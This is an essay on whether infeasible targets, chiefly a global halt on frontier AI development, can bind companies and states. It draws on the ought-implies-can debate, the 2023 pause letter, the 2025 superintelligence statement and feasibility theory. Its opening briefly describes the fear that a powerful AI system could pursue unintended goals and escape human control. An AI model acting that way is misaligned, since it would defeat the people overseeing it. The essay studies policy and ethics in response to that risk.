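# Whether unachievable safety targets for frontier AI can create binding obligations

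## The question: can a target that nobody can meet bind anybody?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with several Chinese developers some months behind. Many researchers, including some who build these systems, fear that a much stronger one could pursue goals nobody intended and that people would be unable to stop it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) describe this danger as a mismatch between an AI system's goals and human values that ends in catastrophe. Alignment is the attempt to prevent this by making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, but current methods are imperfect.

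One proposed response is to halt until the methods are better. In a halt, developers stop building more capable frontier AI until they meet a stated safety condition. A halt is global if every actor able to build such systems stops, and unilateral if only one does. A milder option is pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

People who want a global halt usually say that the world ought to halt. A common reply is that it cannot, because companies and states compete and each expects a rival to carry on. It is easy to conclude from this that nobody has a duty to halt. Whether that follows depends largely on whose duty is in question and what "cannot" means.

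### Two public demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, at once and for six months or longer. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make complying systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. By early May 2023 it had 27,565 signatures.

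A few days later, the Future of Life Institute narrowed the demand further. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and that the total computation used in a training run could serve as the dividing line. No pause followed. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) observes that systems more powerful than GPT-4 are already in use and development continues.

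The second demand came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. The statement has since gathered 71,390 signatures. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

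The 2023 letter had named addressees (the labs first, governments if the labs failed), a minimum duration and a rough technical threshold. The 2025 statement has no addressee and doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition. Even signatories read it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and took it as a request for adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* interprets it as a way to make it common knowledge that many people object to bringing superintelligence about under present conditions, which need not involve any particular policy. This vagueness probably helped the statement collect signatures, but it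 also makes it hard to say what act or omission would violate it.

Neither text amounts to a worldwide halt until alignment is solved. The 2023 pause could have ended after six months regardless of progress on alignment, and the 2025 prohibition covers only superintelligence, so developers could keep building stronger systems short of that level. Bradley and Saad come closer. They raise the possibility of a global moratorium on systems more advanced than current frontier models, at least until there is an adequate plan for alignment and for the ethical treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out a long halt in legal terms.

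### Moral duty, law and promise

An unachievable target could bind an actor in three ways. The first is as a moral duty, which does not depend on the actor's consent. If the argument for the duty is sound, even a company that rejects the argument has the duty. Bradley and Saad make this kind of argument when they conclude that humanity should delay developing AI systems that merit moral consideration until it has resolved the ethical problems of aligning them.

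A legal duty needs a source, such as a statute or a treaty, and a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it. Seventy thousand signatures on a web page create no legal duty, and neither does a draft treaty that no state has adopted, however good the reasons for it.

A promise binds an actor because the actor made it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law treats the interruption of AI systems, cites a commitment in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards to match that level. It is debatable whether a published company policy is a promise in the full sense, and to whom. But if it is, OpenAI is obliged to halt because it said it would, and critics need not first show that halting is morally required.

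Inability need not affect moral, legal and promised duties in the same way. Suppose a merchant promises goods that turn out to be unobtainable. On most views, the merchant cannot have a duty to deliver them. The merchant may well owe the buyer compensation, though, so showing that inability cancels moral duties does not settle what happens to legal or promised ones.

### Out of reach for whom, and for how long

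Feasibility concerns whether an agent would bring about an outcome if it tried, or how likely it would be to do so, and the answer depends on the agent. Any AI company can stop its own training runs, though it would have to give something up, but it can't stop everyone else's. All the capable companies and their governments could stop every run if they acted together, because no one else would be able to carry one out.

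People who discuss a halt often confuse these cases. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected to the 2025 statement on the grounds that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but it has little bearing on an agreement that includes China. Staff at the Future of Life Institute recognized the difference in 2023 when they wrote that the labs themselves would probably like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The institute offered no evidence about what the labs privately wanted, so this is a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

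Whether a target can be met depends as much on how long it must be met as on who must meet it. Sekatskaya sees "virtually no chance" that the world will freeze development voluntarily, through genuine political consensus. In her view, a freeze is the safest option only if it is permanent and universal, and no one can reliably enforce such a ban among rival states. A permanent halt can fail in any year, so a halt that must last only until a condition is met is an easier target. If that condition is unattainable, however, the temporary halt becomes permanent.

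A forum post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, goes further and makes the obstacle part of the structure of the competition. A pause could work, on this account, only if four things were true:

- the game between the rivals continued indefinitely
- each could verify that the others complied
- pausing were the rational choice for each
- uncertainty favoured caution

The post denies all four and concludes that no rational, self-preserving actor can choose to pause, however dangerous it believes superintelligence to be. If that is right, waiting will not help. But this is an odd use of "can". Nothing in logic or physics prevents a global halt, and an actor with overwhelming reasons to refuse an act may still be able to perform it. A government that would never close its data centres, for example, still has the power to close them. Verification is a different sort of obstacle, since better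 inspection technology could remove it.

### The argument under test

With these distinctions in hand, the argument from impossibility can be put in three steps.

1. An actor has a duty to do something only if the actor can do it.
2. No actor can now bring about a global halt.
3. So no actor has a duty to bring one about.

Step 1 is the principle that ought implies can, which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, the principle is O(p) → ◇p, or "if p is obligatory, then p is possible". The argument uses the equivalent form ¬◇p → ¬O(p), or "if p is impossible, then p is not obligatory".

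The argument is valid as long as its words keep the same meaning throughout, but two of them tend to shift. The first is "actor". If it means a single company or state, step 2 is almost trivially true, because a global halt by definition requires everyone. Step 3 then means only that no single actor has to produce the halt alone, and hardly any advocate of a halt has claimed that one does. If "actor" means all the capable companies and states as a group, step 3 becomes a conclusion worth disputing, but step 2 becomes a disputable claim about politics. It is also unclear whether a group that has never organised itself can have duties at all.

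The other ambiguous word is "now". It could mean that nobody can make development stop this year, or that nothing anyone does this year could lead to a halt at any later date. The evidence is much better for the first reading, but only the second would rule out a duty to start working today towards a halt.

Both premises have opponents. Some philosophers reject step 1, and others accept it with exceptions, for instance for people who caused their own inability.

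Step 2 has drawn more argument in the debate about AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that most criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence concerns its feasibility. These critics argue that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a moratorium is against every state's self-interest and will not happen. Roussel and colleagues respond with a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing serves a state's self-interest once it estimates that the harm from losing control of superintelligence is high enough relative to the gains from winning. They concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" and that self-interest would not be enough, because practical obstacles such as the lack of verification could still prevent one. Their model is therefore a stronger argument against the claim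 that a moratorium will never be feasible than against the claim that it is not feasible now.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts the common wisdom on more practical grounds. She asks what exactly the difficulty is when four of the people apparently swept along by the race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. This is a challenge to anyone who treats the race as beyond human control, but those four people may be sincere and each still unwilling to stop first.

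Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion covers only one act, bringing about a global halt. It does not cover stopping one's own training runs, pressing a government to negotiate, paying for research on verification, or refraining from making a later agreement harder. An actor can do each of these things, so step 1 is no excuse for leaving them undone. Bradley and Saad similarly call the option of a global moratorium "admittedly fleeting and perhaps unrealistic" and tentatively suggest measures they consider more feasible, including bans on particular AI architectures and funding for safety research. Whether such lesser measures are duties, and whose, needs a separate argument, because the failure of a large duty does not imply that a smaller one takes its place.

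### Infeasible and undesirable

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed legislation for pacing instead. These two objections need separate answers. "Infeasible" means that attempts at a halt would fail, while "undesirable" means that the world would be worse off if they succeeded.

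Amodei gave three reasons against a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The first reason applies only if some rivals ignore the halt, so in this case a halt is undesirable because universal compliance is infeasible. The other two would apply even if every laboratory in the world complied, because if AI can be built safely without stopping, a halt delays cures and economic growth for little gain.

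An older essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, mixes the same two kinds of objection. It argues that a pause would harm alignment research by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which would happen even if everyone complied. It also argues that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, which is a worry about imperfect compliance.

Sekatskaya grants that a permanent and universal freeze would be the safest course, but rejects it as unenforceable. Roussel and colleagues treat desirability as the easier half of the debate. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans held that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and conclude that the proposal has broad support "at the level of desirability". But a poll measures what people want. It may be good evidence that a government could adopt a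 halt without losing an election, which concerns feasibility. It is weaker evidence that a halt would do more good than harm, and no evidence about opinion in China.

The two objections have different consequences for the lesser duties. If a halt is desirable but infeasible, there may still be a duty to work towards one, or at least to keep the option open. If a halt is undesirable, there is no such duty, since nobody is obliged to work towards a bad outcome, even an achievable one. Answering someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake therefore requires addressing the risks of continuing, the benefits a halt would forgo and the prospects of alignment research, rather than whether a halt is achievable.

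Amodei's position has shifted, or at least become more precise. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the American industry should not pause unilaterally, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He said a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for work on safety and alignment. He put the chances of China's joining one at "very low", but added "but we should try". These statements are difficult to square with calling every pause undesirable, unless his November remark was about a pause without China. In that case, a pause that included China would be worth having but improbable. His conclusion from the low odds is also very different from step 3, because he thinks "we" should still make the attempt.

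## Philosophical argument: what inability excuses

Philosophers have defended several different principles under the name ought implies can. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, state what these have in common: an agent, J, has a duty to perform an act, K, only if J is able to perform it. Because people gain and lose both duties and abilities, a careful version also needs a time:

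O(J, K, t) → C(J, K, t)

Here O means "ought to do", C means "can do", and t is when J has the duty, which may be well before the time to act. Anyone who pleads inability relies on the contrapositive, ¬C(J, K, t) → ¬O(J, K, t).

How much this excuses depends on what "can" means. In the weakest version, it means logical possibility, so nobody has a duty to do something self-contradictory. Most opponents of the fuller principle accept this version, but it doesn't help someone who rejects a global halt, because a halt involves no contradiction. A version based on physical ability excuses more. For example, I have no duty to lift a truck with my bare hands. But frontier AI developers, taken together, are physically able to switch off their training runs.

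Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version of "ought implies can" in which "can" means having both the ability and the opportunity at the time of the duty. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and an agent has the opportunity if the situation lets her use them. Even an excellent chess player lacks the opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. But a woman who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet still can do it in Vranas's sense, and so can someone who would die in the attempt. By this standard, a company that would go bankrupt if it stopped training new models can still stop, but it lacks the opportunity to bring about a global halt by itself.

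Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, proposes a looser link between duty and ability, in which an agent may have a duty she can no longer fulfil, provided she could have fulfilled it when she acquired it. His "can" is stricter than Vranas's in one respect, because it depends on the agent's economic, institutional and psychological resources. He limits the principle to individual people and takes no position on institutions, so applying it to a company extends his view.

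### Why inability might excuse, and why it might not

One argument for the principle starts from deliberation. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined being driven onto the French coast by a gale. It makes no sense to wonder whether to land in France when the gale leaves no choice. Darren Bradley (not the Bradley of Bradley and Saad) sets out the reasoning in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024). On this view, duties exist to guide action, and if nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, that would explain why nobody can sensibly deliberate about doing it.

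The other main argument is about fairness. Mizrahi, in *Ought, Can, and Presupposition*, quotes a version by John Martin Fischer. If people could have duties beyond their abilities, and if failing in a duty makes a person blameworthy, then some people would be blameworthy for things they could not avoid, which Fischer finds unfair. (Mizrahi isn't persuaded, and his own experiment found many people ready to say "ought" while denying "can".)

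Vranas argues more formally that a duty to act implies a reason to act, that a reason to act is always a reason for some potential action, and that an agent's potential actions are those she has the ability and opportunity to perform. He admits that the second step may be more controversial than the principle that ought implies can, since someone might think people have reason to do whatever would be good for them, possible or not. He replies that a mother would then have a reason to run faster than light if that would save her baby from a train. It seems right that she has no such reason, but it is less obvious that people have no reason to do things that ordinary, temporary obstacles prevent them from doing.

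Opponents attack both main arguments. Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, denies that moral duties must give guidance. Patarroyo, in *Ought without Ability*, revisits the dispute between Erasmus and Martin Luther over free will. Erasmus thought it absurd for God to command what people could not do. Luther answered that such commands teach people their own weakness, much as a doctor may tell an overconfident patient to do something impossible to show him how ill he is. This shows that an impossible command can have a purpose, but it is weaker evidence that the command binds, since a patient who fails the test hasn't wronged anybody.

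The fairness argument is weak where it links duty to blame. LSE's *Rocks and Hard Places* considers a woman who must either kill her patients without their consent or abandon them. She does not deserve blame, but her feeling that she has failed is a fitting response to a requirement she could not meet. If someone can fail a duty without deserving blame, an impossible duty need not be unfair. A defender of the principle can still ask what such a duty adds if it neither guides the woman's choice nor justifies blaming her.

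Darren Bradley suspects that the two sides are using "ought" differently. People use the word to express an ideal, to advise, or to blame. An "ought" that expresses an ideal can hold even if the ideal is unachievable. Advice must be achievable, so inability defeats an "ought" used to advise. It also defeats one used to blame, unless the agent is at fault for the inability.

His distinction helps interpret public demands about AI. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is not addressed to anyone in particular, is easiest to understand as an ideal. If it is one, the objection that nobody can now achieve it would fail, but the statement would also not give any particular company or state a duty.

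### The missed appointment

The best-known difficulty for "ought implies can" concerns people who make themselves unable to do their duty. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published the standard case in 1984, and *Promessas impossíveis, situações de conflito moral e o princípio deve implica pode* (Ruffino 1998) quotes it at length. At noon Adams promises to meet Brown at 6:00. At 5:00 he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer arrive on time. If ought implies can, his duty to meet Brown ends at that moment. But if Adams telephones at 6:00, Brown will naturally tell him, "You ought to be here", even knowing that he can't be. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that Adams still has the duty after he has lost the ability to fulfil it.

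In a variant, Adams could never have come because his car would be unavailable, and he knew this at noon. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that Adams still ought to come and has to excuse breaking the promise, and argues that making it was wrong only because Adams ought to keep it. Ruffino disagrees, arguing that making a promise one can't keep is wrong because it raises expectations one knows will be disappointed, whether or not there was ever a duty to keep it.

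Ruffino answers the original case by separating three moments: the promise, the last moment at which Adams could still set off in time, and the appointment. Until it is too late to set off, "Adams ought to meet Brown" describes a real duty. After that, someone who says it is condemning Adams for what he failed to do earlier.

Vranas holds a similar view and gives reasons to think that the duty ends when the ability does. Suppose you promised to return a rare book to a friend by 9:00, but lost it abroad yesterday. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would please your friend just as much. You should clearly buy it and hand it over. If the old duty still existed, you would have to deliver both copies, and nobody thinks you do. So the old duty had already ended by 8:30.

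Losing a duty in this way doesn't clear the agent of responsibility. Vranas imagines a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9:00 and at 8:30 boards a plane to Seattle. Once the plane has left, he has no duty to be in Boston at 9:00. But when he boarded, he still had that duty, and also a duty to avoid anything that would make him miss the wedding. He is to blame for boarding and answerable for the bad consequences, including the bride's humiliation. He also acquires new duties that he can fulfil, including at least a duty to apologize. Similarly, a debtor who loses the money must repay it as soon as possible, perhaps with interest. The principle therefore allows people to escape some duties, but usually leaves them with blame or new duties.

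Bassford objects that a duty that holds all things considered doesn't just vanish. Either a weightier duty displaces it or someone with the right to do so releases the agent, and Brown has not released Adams. On Bassford's view, Adams still ought to meet Brown because he once could have. The disagreement matters less in practice than it may appear, because both philosophers hold that Adams did wrong and neither would tell him to be at the restaurant in five minutes.

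Peter Graham also attacked the principle in 2011, using the case of a man with an irresistible compulsion to kill an innocent person. A bystander may use force to prevent the killing, and Graham takes this as evidence that the man would be acting wrongly, though he can't help it. If so, the man has a duty to refrain that he can't fulfil. Mizrahi reports that Littlejohn doesn't share Graham's intuitions and thinks opponents of consequentialism can account for such cases without giving up the principle. For example, the victim's right not to be killed might be enough to justify force against anyone who threatens it, guilty or not. That reply seems at least as plausible as Graham's explanation. On either account, an agent's inability to stop itself is a poor reason for others not to intervene.

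### A developer that pleads the race

Suppose an AI developer helped start a race. It hired aggressively, released systems earlier than its competitors wanted to, and told investors it would be first. Now it says it would like to stop but the race prevents it. Is it in the same position as Adams?

In one respect it is worse off, since it has not lost the ability in question. It can stop its own training runs. What it can't do is stop them and also keep its place at the frontier. Perhaps it believes that it has a duty to stay there, so that careful people have some influence over the technology. Then it faces a conflict between duties, and Ruffino sets out Bernard Williams's analysis of how such conflicts interact with ought implies can:

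1. I ought to do a.
2. I ought to do b.
3. I cannot do both a and b.
4. If separate duties always add up to a joint one, I ought to do both.
5. If ought implies can, it is not the case that I ought to do both.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up the assumption that a duty to do a and a duty to do b together imply a duty to do both. Inability then removes only the duty to do both. The developer still has to show that staying at the frontier matters more than stopping, and its inability to do both does not help show this.

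The comparison with Adams is weaker for a global halt, which a single developer cannot secure. Adams destroyed an ability he certainly had, whereas a single developer probably never had the power to secure a global halt, so even Bassford's "could have" would not give it a surviving duty to do so. It could, however, have refrained from making a joint halt harder. If it had a duty to keep that option open, it broke the duty while it could still comply, as the man in Boston did when he boarded his plane.

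Whether the developer had such a duty depends partly on what it could foresee. Darren Bradley argues that people who caused their own inability are not excused by it, because people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A developer that publicly predicted a dangerous race while entering it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee one, but a developer that sincerely expected its lead to prevent a race may have made an honest mistake. Someone else might also have started the race a year later. Adams has no comparable defence, because nobody else would have made him miss dinner.

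If the developer was at fault, Vranas's account suggests that it now has substitute duties. It might owe the public a frank account of its conduct, or help in making an agreement possible. The account doesn't settle how large these duties are. Buying the second copy of the book makes the friend whole, while nothing that one company can do is a close substitute for a global halt. (Treaty law has its own rule for parties that bring about their own impossibility.)

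The timing also differs. Adams's failure is complete by 6:01, but a race continues, and a developer that speeds it up this year makes a new decision that it could avoid. Its inability to undo the first decision does not excuse the latest one.

### Professor Procrastinate, or what an agent won't do

An agent can often do the right thing but predictably will not. Philosophers disagree about whether this changes what the agent ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman). Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known version in 1986.

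Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, though nothing prevents him from writing it. The outcomes, from best to worst, are these:

1. He accepts and writes the review.
2. He declines, and someone less suitable writes it.
3. He accepts and does not write it.

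According to actualism, an agent ought to perform an act if its outcome would be better than that of anything else she could do instead. Accepting would lead to the worst outcome, so Procrastinate ought to decline. According to possibilism, an agent ought to perform an act if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Procrastinate can accept and write, so he ought to accept.

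Each view has an uncomfortable result. The possibilist holds that Procrastinate has a duty to accept, even though accepting will leave everyone worse off. The actualist excuses him from accepting because of a fault he could correct whenever he liked.

Suppose other states invite a government to join a global halt. It could sign and comply, but if it signs it will cheat. Secret cheating would be worse than no agreement, because the cheating government would build the strongest systems while the others kept to the halt. A possibilist will say that the government ought to sign, while an actualist will say that it ought not to, and might prefer that it pursue a weaker measure that it would respect.

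It would be a mistake to infer that the actualist excuses the government. If one applies the actualist test to signing and complying as a single course of action, that course comes out best, so the government ought to take it. Jackson and Pargetter accept this kind of result: Procrastinate ought to accept and write, although he ought not to accept. To say so they have to reject a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "ought distributes through conjunction":

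O(A ∧ B) → O(A) ∧ O(B)

By this rule, a duty to do A and B implies a duty to do A. Many people find the rule hard to give up. But whichever side is right about it, the government still ought to sign and comply, and its unwillingness affects only the separate question of whether it should sign.

Another case in Goldman's 1978 paper bears on the argument that a developer should hurry because it is going to build dangerous systems anyway. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes, which is illegal there. Since she will change lanes, she will disrupt traffic less if she accelerates. If she accelerates and stays in her lane, she will hit the truck. The best course is to stay in her lane at her present speed, and she could do so at that moment. Yet an actualist seems committed to saying that she ought to accelerate, which is hard to believe. A developer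 reasons in the same way if it treats its own intention to build as a fixed fact and concludes that it ought to build faster.

The reasoning changes if the developer says that *others* will build anyway. The developer cannot make other agents' choices for them, so possibilists also have to take those choices as given. Actualism and possibilism therefore disagree about how to treat a company's or a state's predictions of its own behaviour. They disagree about predictions of what "humanity" will do only if humanity counts as one agent.

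Both sides also usually write as though there were a definite fact about what an agent would do. *Probabilism* offers a third view, meant for a future that is still open. No one could have more than a probability for what a government will do two elections from now. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt the government keeps is worth 10, no agreement 4 and a broken halt 0. Signing then has the higher expected value if the chance of compliance is above 40%. On this view, a poor record of keeping agreements counts against signing without making it impossible, and anything that makes cheating harder, such as inspection, strengthens the case for signing.

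### Kant on goals that nobody has reached

Critics of a halt argue that because we cannot achieve one, we have no duty to. Kant, after whom the principle that "ought implies can" is named, mostly argued in the other direction, that because we have a duty, we must be able to fulfil it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he wrote that we should estimate human powers by the moral law, not the law by what experience suggests people can manage. Stern argues that the usual arguments for "ought implies can" are too weak to support reducing duties to fit people's capacities.

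Kant applied this reasoning to politics in 1793, in an essay on the common saying that something may be correct in theory but is of no use in practice. Its third part is a reply to Moses Mendelssohn, who had held that individuals make moral progress while humanity as a whole only swings back and forth. Kant's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every generation has a duty to influence the next so that humanity keeps improving.
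2. A duty makes sense only if its goal is possible, so people with this duty may assume that improvement is possible. They need not prove it.
3. Whoever wants to cancel the duty must therefore prove that the goal is impossible.
4. History gives grounds for doubt, but doubt is not proof.
5. That something has not succeeded so far does not show that it never will. This would be a bad reason to give up even a technical project, such as travel by balloon, and it is a worse reason to give up a moral one.

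Kant used a comparison from the law of debt to argue that nobody should trade a duty for the advice not to attempt the impracticable. The duty is like a debt whose amount is settled, while the advice is like a claim still in dispute.

He had a definite political goal, a lawful order among states that would end war. He thought the growing cost of wars and armaments, rather than goodwill, would eventually push states into it. He had no faith in a balance of power, which he compared to a house that its architect had balanced so perfectly that it fell when a sparrow landed on it.

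If Kant is right, the argument from impossibility loses much of its force against a duty to work towards a global halt, because nobody has shown that a halt will always be impossible. Developers ignored the call for a pause in 2023, but this shows only that one attempt failed. Amodei's remark that China is very unlikely to join a pause "but we should try" is close to Kant's view, although for Kant the duty to try would not depend on the odds of success.

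But shifting the burden of proof achieves less than it seems to, because Kant assumes from the start that each generation owes improvement to the next. Few people would deny this general duty. A global halt is one proposed means of protecting later generations. Someone who thinks a halt would deprive those generations of cures and wealth, or leave them under worse governments, can accept every step of Kant's argument and still oppose a halt. The argument gives a reason not to abandon a goal too early, but it doesn't show that the goal is good or that a particular policy is the way to reach it.

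Kant also sets a standard of proof that critics can almost never meet, since it is hard to imagine what would demonstrate that states will never agree to something. If only a demonstration counts against a goal, every worthwhile political goal survives, including goals that compete for the same money and attention. For example, preparing for a global halt and strengthening defences against dangerous AI are both possible, but a government with a limited budget can't sensibly divide its spending between them without asking how likely each is to succeed. So even if probability has no bearing on whether the duty exists, as Kant held, it does affect how much to do about it.

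A further difficulty is that Kant assumed a long series of generations in which progress might be interrupted but would never end, so if one century failed, the next could take up the task. People who want a halt fear an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, there may be only a few years in which a halt could prevent this, and after that the goal really will be impossible. Kant's argument gives them a reason not to give up during that period, but it does not justify waiting for a more enlightened generation. A duty with a deadline may require more of the people alive now than Kant asked of his readers.

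## Philosophical argument: when political difficulty counts as inability

Most people who call a global halt impossible mean that governments and companies will not agree to one. Their claim therefore depends largely on whether refusal is a kind of inability. Political philosophers have argued about this for years, mostly in relation to equality, open borders and climate policy.

Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, distinguishes being unlikely to do something from being unable to do it. The chance that he will dance like a chicken during a lecture is very close to zero, but he could easily do it. An act doesn't get harder as it gets less likely, so even a probability of zero would not show that he is unable to perform it. Estlund accepts "ought implies can" for the sake of argument, but denies that people are free of a duty merely because they are unlikely to fulfil it.

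Estlund's best-known case, which Southwood discusses at length in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, is about a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish where he shouldn't. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness, but he is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to stop. Either he won't really try, or he will give up when he might have succeeded. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from taking his rubbish to the kerb. It would not help Bill if everyone else were just as selfish. Each person who made the same plea would deserve the same answer, so even a trait that all human beings share would excuse nobody.

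Estlund concludes that a standard of justice can be correct even if no society will ever meet it, as long as societies are able to meet it. He calls a theory with such standards "hopeless" and defends it anyway, because the fault lies with the people who fall short. So if justice required a global halt, a confident prediction that governments will refuse would not refute the requirement. Like Kant's argument, this does not show that any particular standard is correct. A global halt also differs from Bill's case, because a government that wants one needs its rivals to cooperate, while Bill can deal with his rubbish alone. Estlund doubts that a requirement on several people always gives any one of them a duty. He illustrates the problem with two surgeons who are each useless to a patient without the other.

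### Objections to Bill's case

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, doubts that Bill is incapable of willing anything. Selfishness makes an effort hard or unlikely, so Bill looks unwilling rather than unable. People with phobias are better examples of inability, and Estlund allows that their condition may excuse them. Gilabert also argues more generally that nobody can do something intentionally without being able to will it. So if a duty to act requires the ability to act, it also requires the ability to will the act, and Estlund cannot accept the first requirement while rejecting the second. The argument seems sound, but it makes little difference to governments, since a cabinet that finds a halt unattractive resembles Bill much more than someone with a phobia.

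Southwood objects to Estlund's argument by imagining a second Bill, so selfish that he has bought a powerful robot and programmed it to defeat any attempt he might make to dispose of his rubbish properly. This Bill really is unable to do it. But if excusing the first Bill was too lenient, excusing the second seems too lenient as well, since he deliberately made his duty impossible to fulfil. Estlund's argument against "ought implies likely" would then work just as well against "ought implies can", which he did not mean to reject.

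One way out is to reserve "ought" for claims that can settle what to do. The man with the robot can't sensibly settle on proper disposal, so in this sense it is false that he ought to do it. But Southwood thinks it is also a mistake to settle on something one is virtually certain not to do, so this reading would release the first Bill from his obligation too.

Southwood is less sure about advice. Someone might tell Bill that he ought to dispose of his rubbish properly, but that if he isn't going to, he should at least pay for an occasional clean-up. There is nothing obviously wrong with that advice. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* includes no such fallback. An advocate who urges a government to join a halt and, failing that, to fund research on verification gives advice that the government can use whether or not it joins.

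### Principles meant to guide action

A common compromise is that justice may demand the infeasible, but what a state ought to do all things considered must be feasible. Southwood, in *Feasibility as a constraint on ‘ought all-things-considered’*, finds this combination in the political theorist Joseph Carens, who argues that justice requires open borders but concedes that they are not a practical proposal. Similarly, someone could hold that justice demands a global halt even though no government ought to pursue one now.

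Southwood thinks the compromise fails. Suppose justice demands that Australia abolish all its social hierarchies, but doing so would destroy the Great Barrier Reef, which is a strong enough reason not to do it. Suppose also that a more powerful country would invade if Australia tried, which makes abolishing them infeasible. Now suppose the danger to the reef disappears. If states ought to do what justice demands unless something outweighs it, Australia now ought to abolish its hierarchies. If states also ought to do only what is feasible, abolishing them must have become feasible, even though the threat of invasion has not changed.

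A defender of the compromise could reply that states ought to do what justice demands only if nothing outweighs it and it is also feasible. Weakening the link between justice and action in this way seems a fairly natural repair, but Southwood rejects it along with other attempts to rescue the compromise.

His own suggestion, in *The feasibility issue*, is that a claim demanding the infeasible is useless to someone deciding what to do but may still be a fair criticism of someone who failed to act. This resembles Darren Bradley's distinction between uses of "ought". Anca Gheaus, by contrast, argues in *The feasibility constraint on the concept of justice* that calling a situation unjust can help guide action even when nobody can fix it, because it gives people something to aspire to.

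Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, separates predicting what people will do from blaming them for it. Suppose campaigners against the death penalty have good reason to think that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The campaigners would be irresponsible to ignore this when planning. But the voters could bring themselves to care about dignity, so the campaigners may still blame them if they don't. Similarly, an advocate of a halt can plan on a government's refusal and still hold the government responsible, because predicting the refusal does not excuse it.

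### Hard and soft constraints

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith 2012) proposed two tests that many later writers have adopted or attacked. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) quotes both. The binary test is whether an outcome is feasible at all for a given agent in given circumstances. An outcome is infeasible if a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature, rules it out. The scalar test is how feasible the outcome is. One outcome is more feasible than another if the agent would be more likely to bring it about by trying, given soft constraints. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, political institutions and culture, lower the chance of success but can change.

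In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) turns the tests into formulas, where P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O if an agent performs act A.

- Binary: O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one act A that some agent can perform.
- Scalar: the feasibility of O is P(O | A*), where A* is the available act that gives O its best chance.

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood suggested in 2007 that an outcome is feasible if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed by trying. All these proposals concern conditional feasibility, the chance of success *if the agent tries*, but they differ over whether to set a threshold. Gilabert opposes a threshold for practical decisions because it hides differences between options that both pass or both fail.

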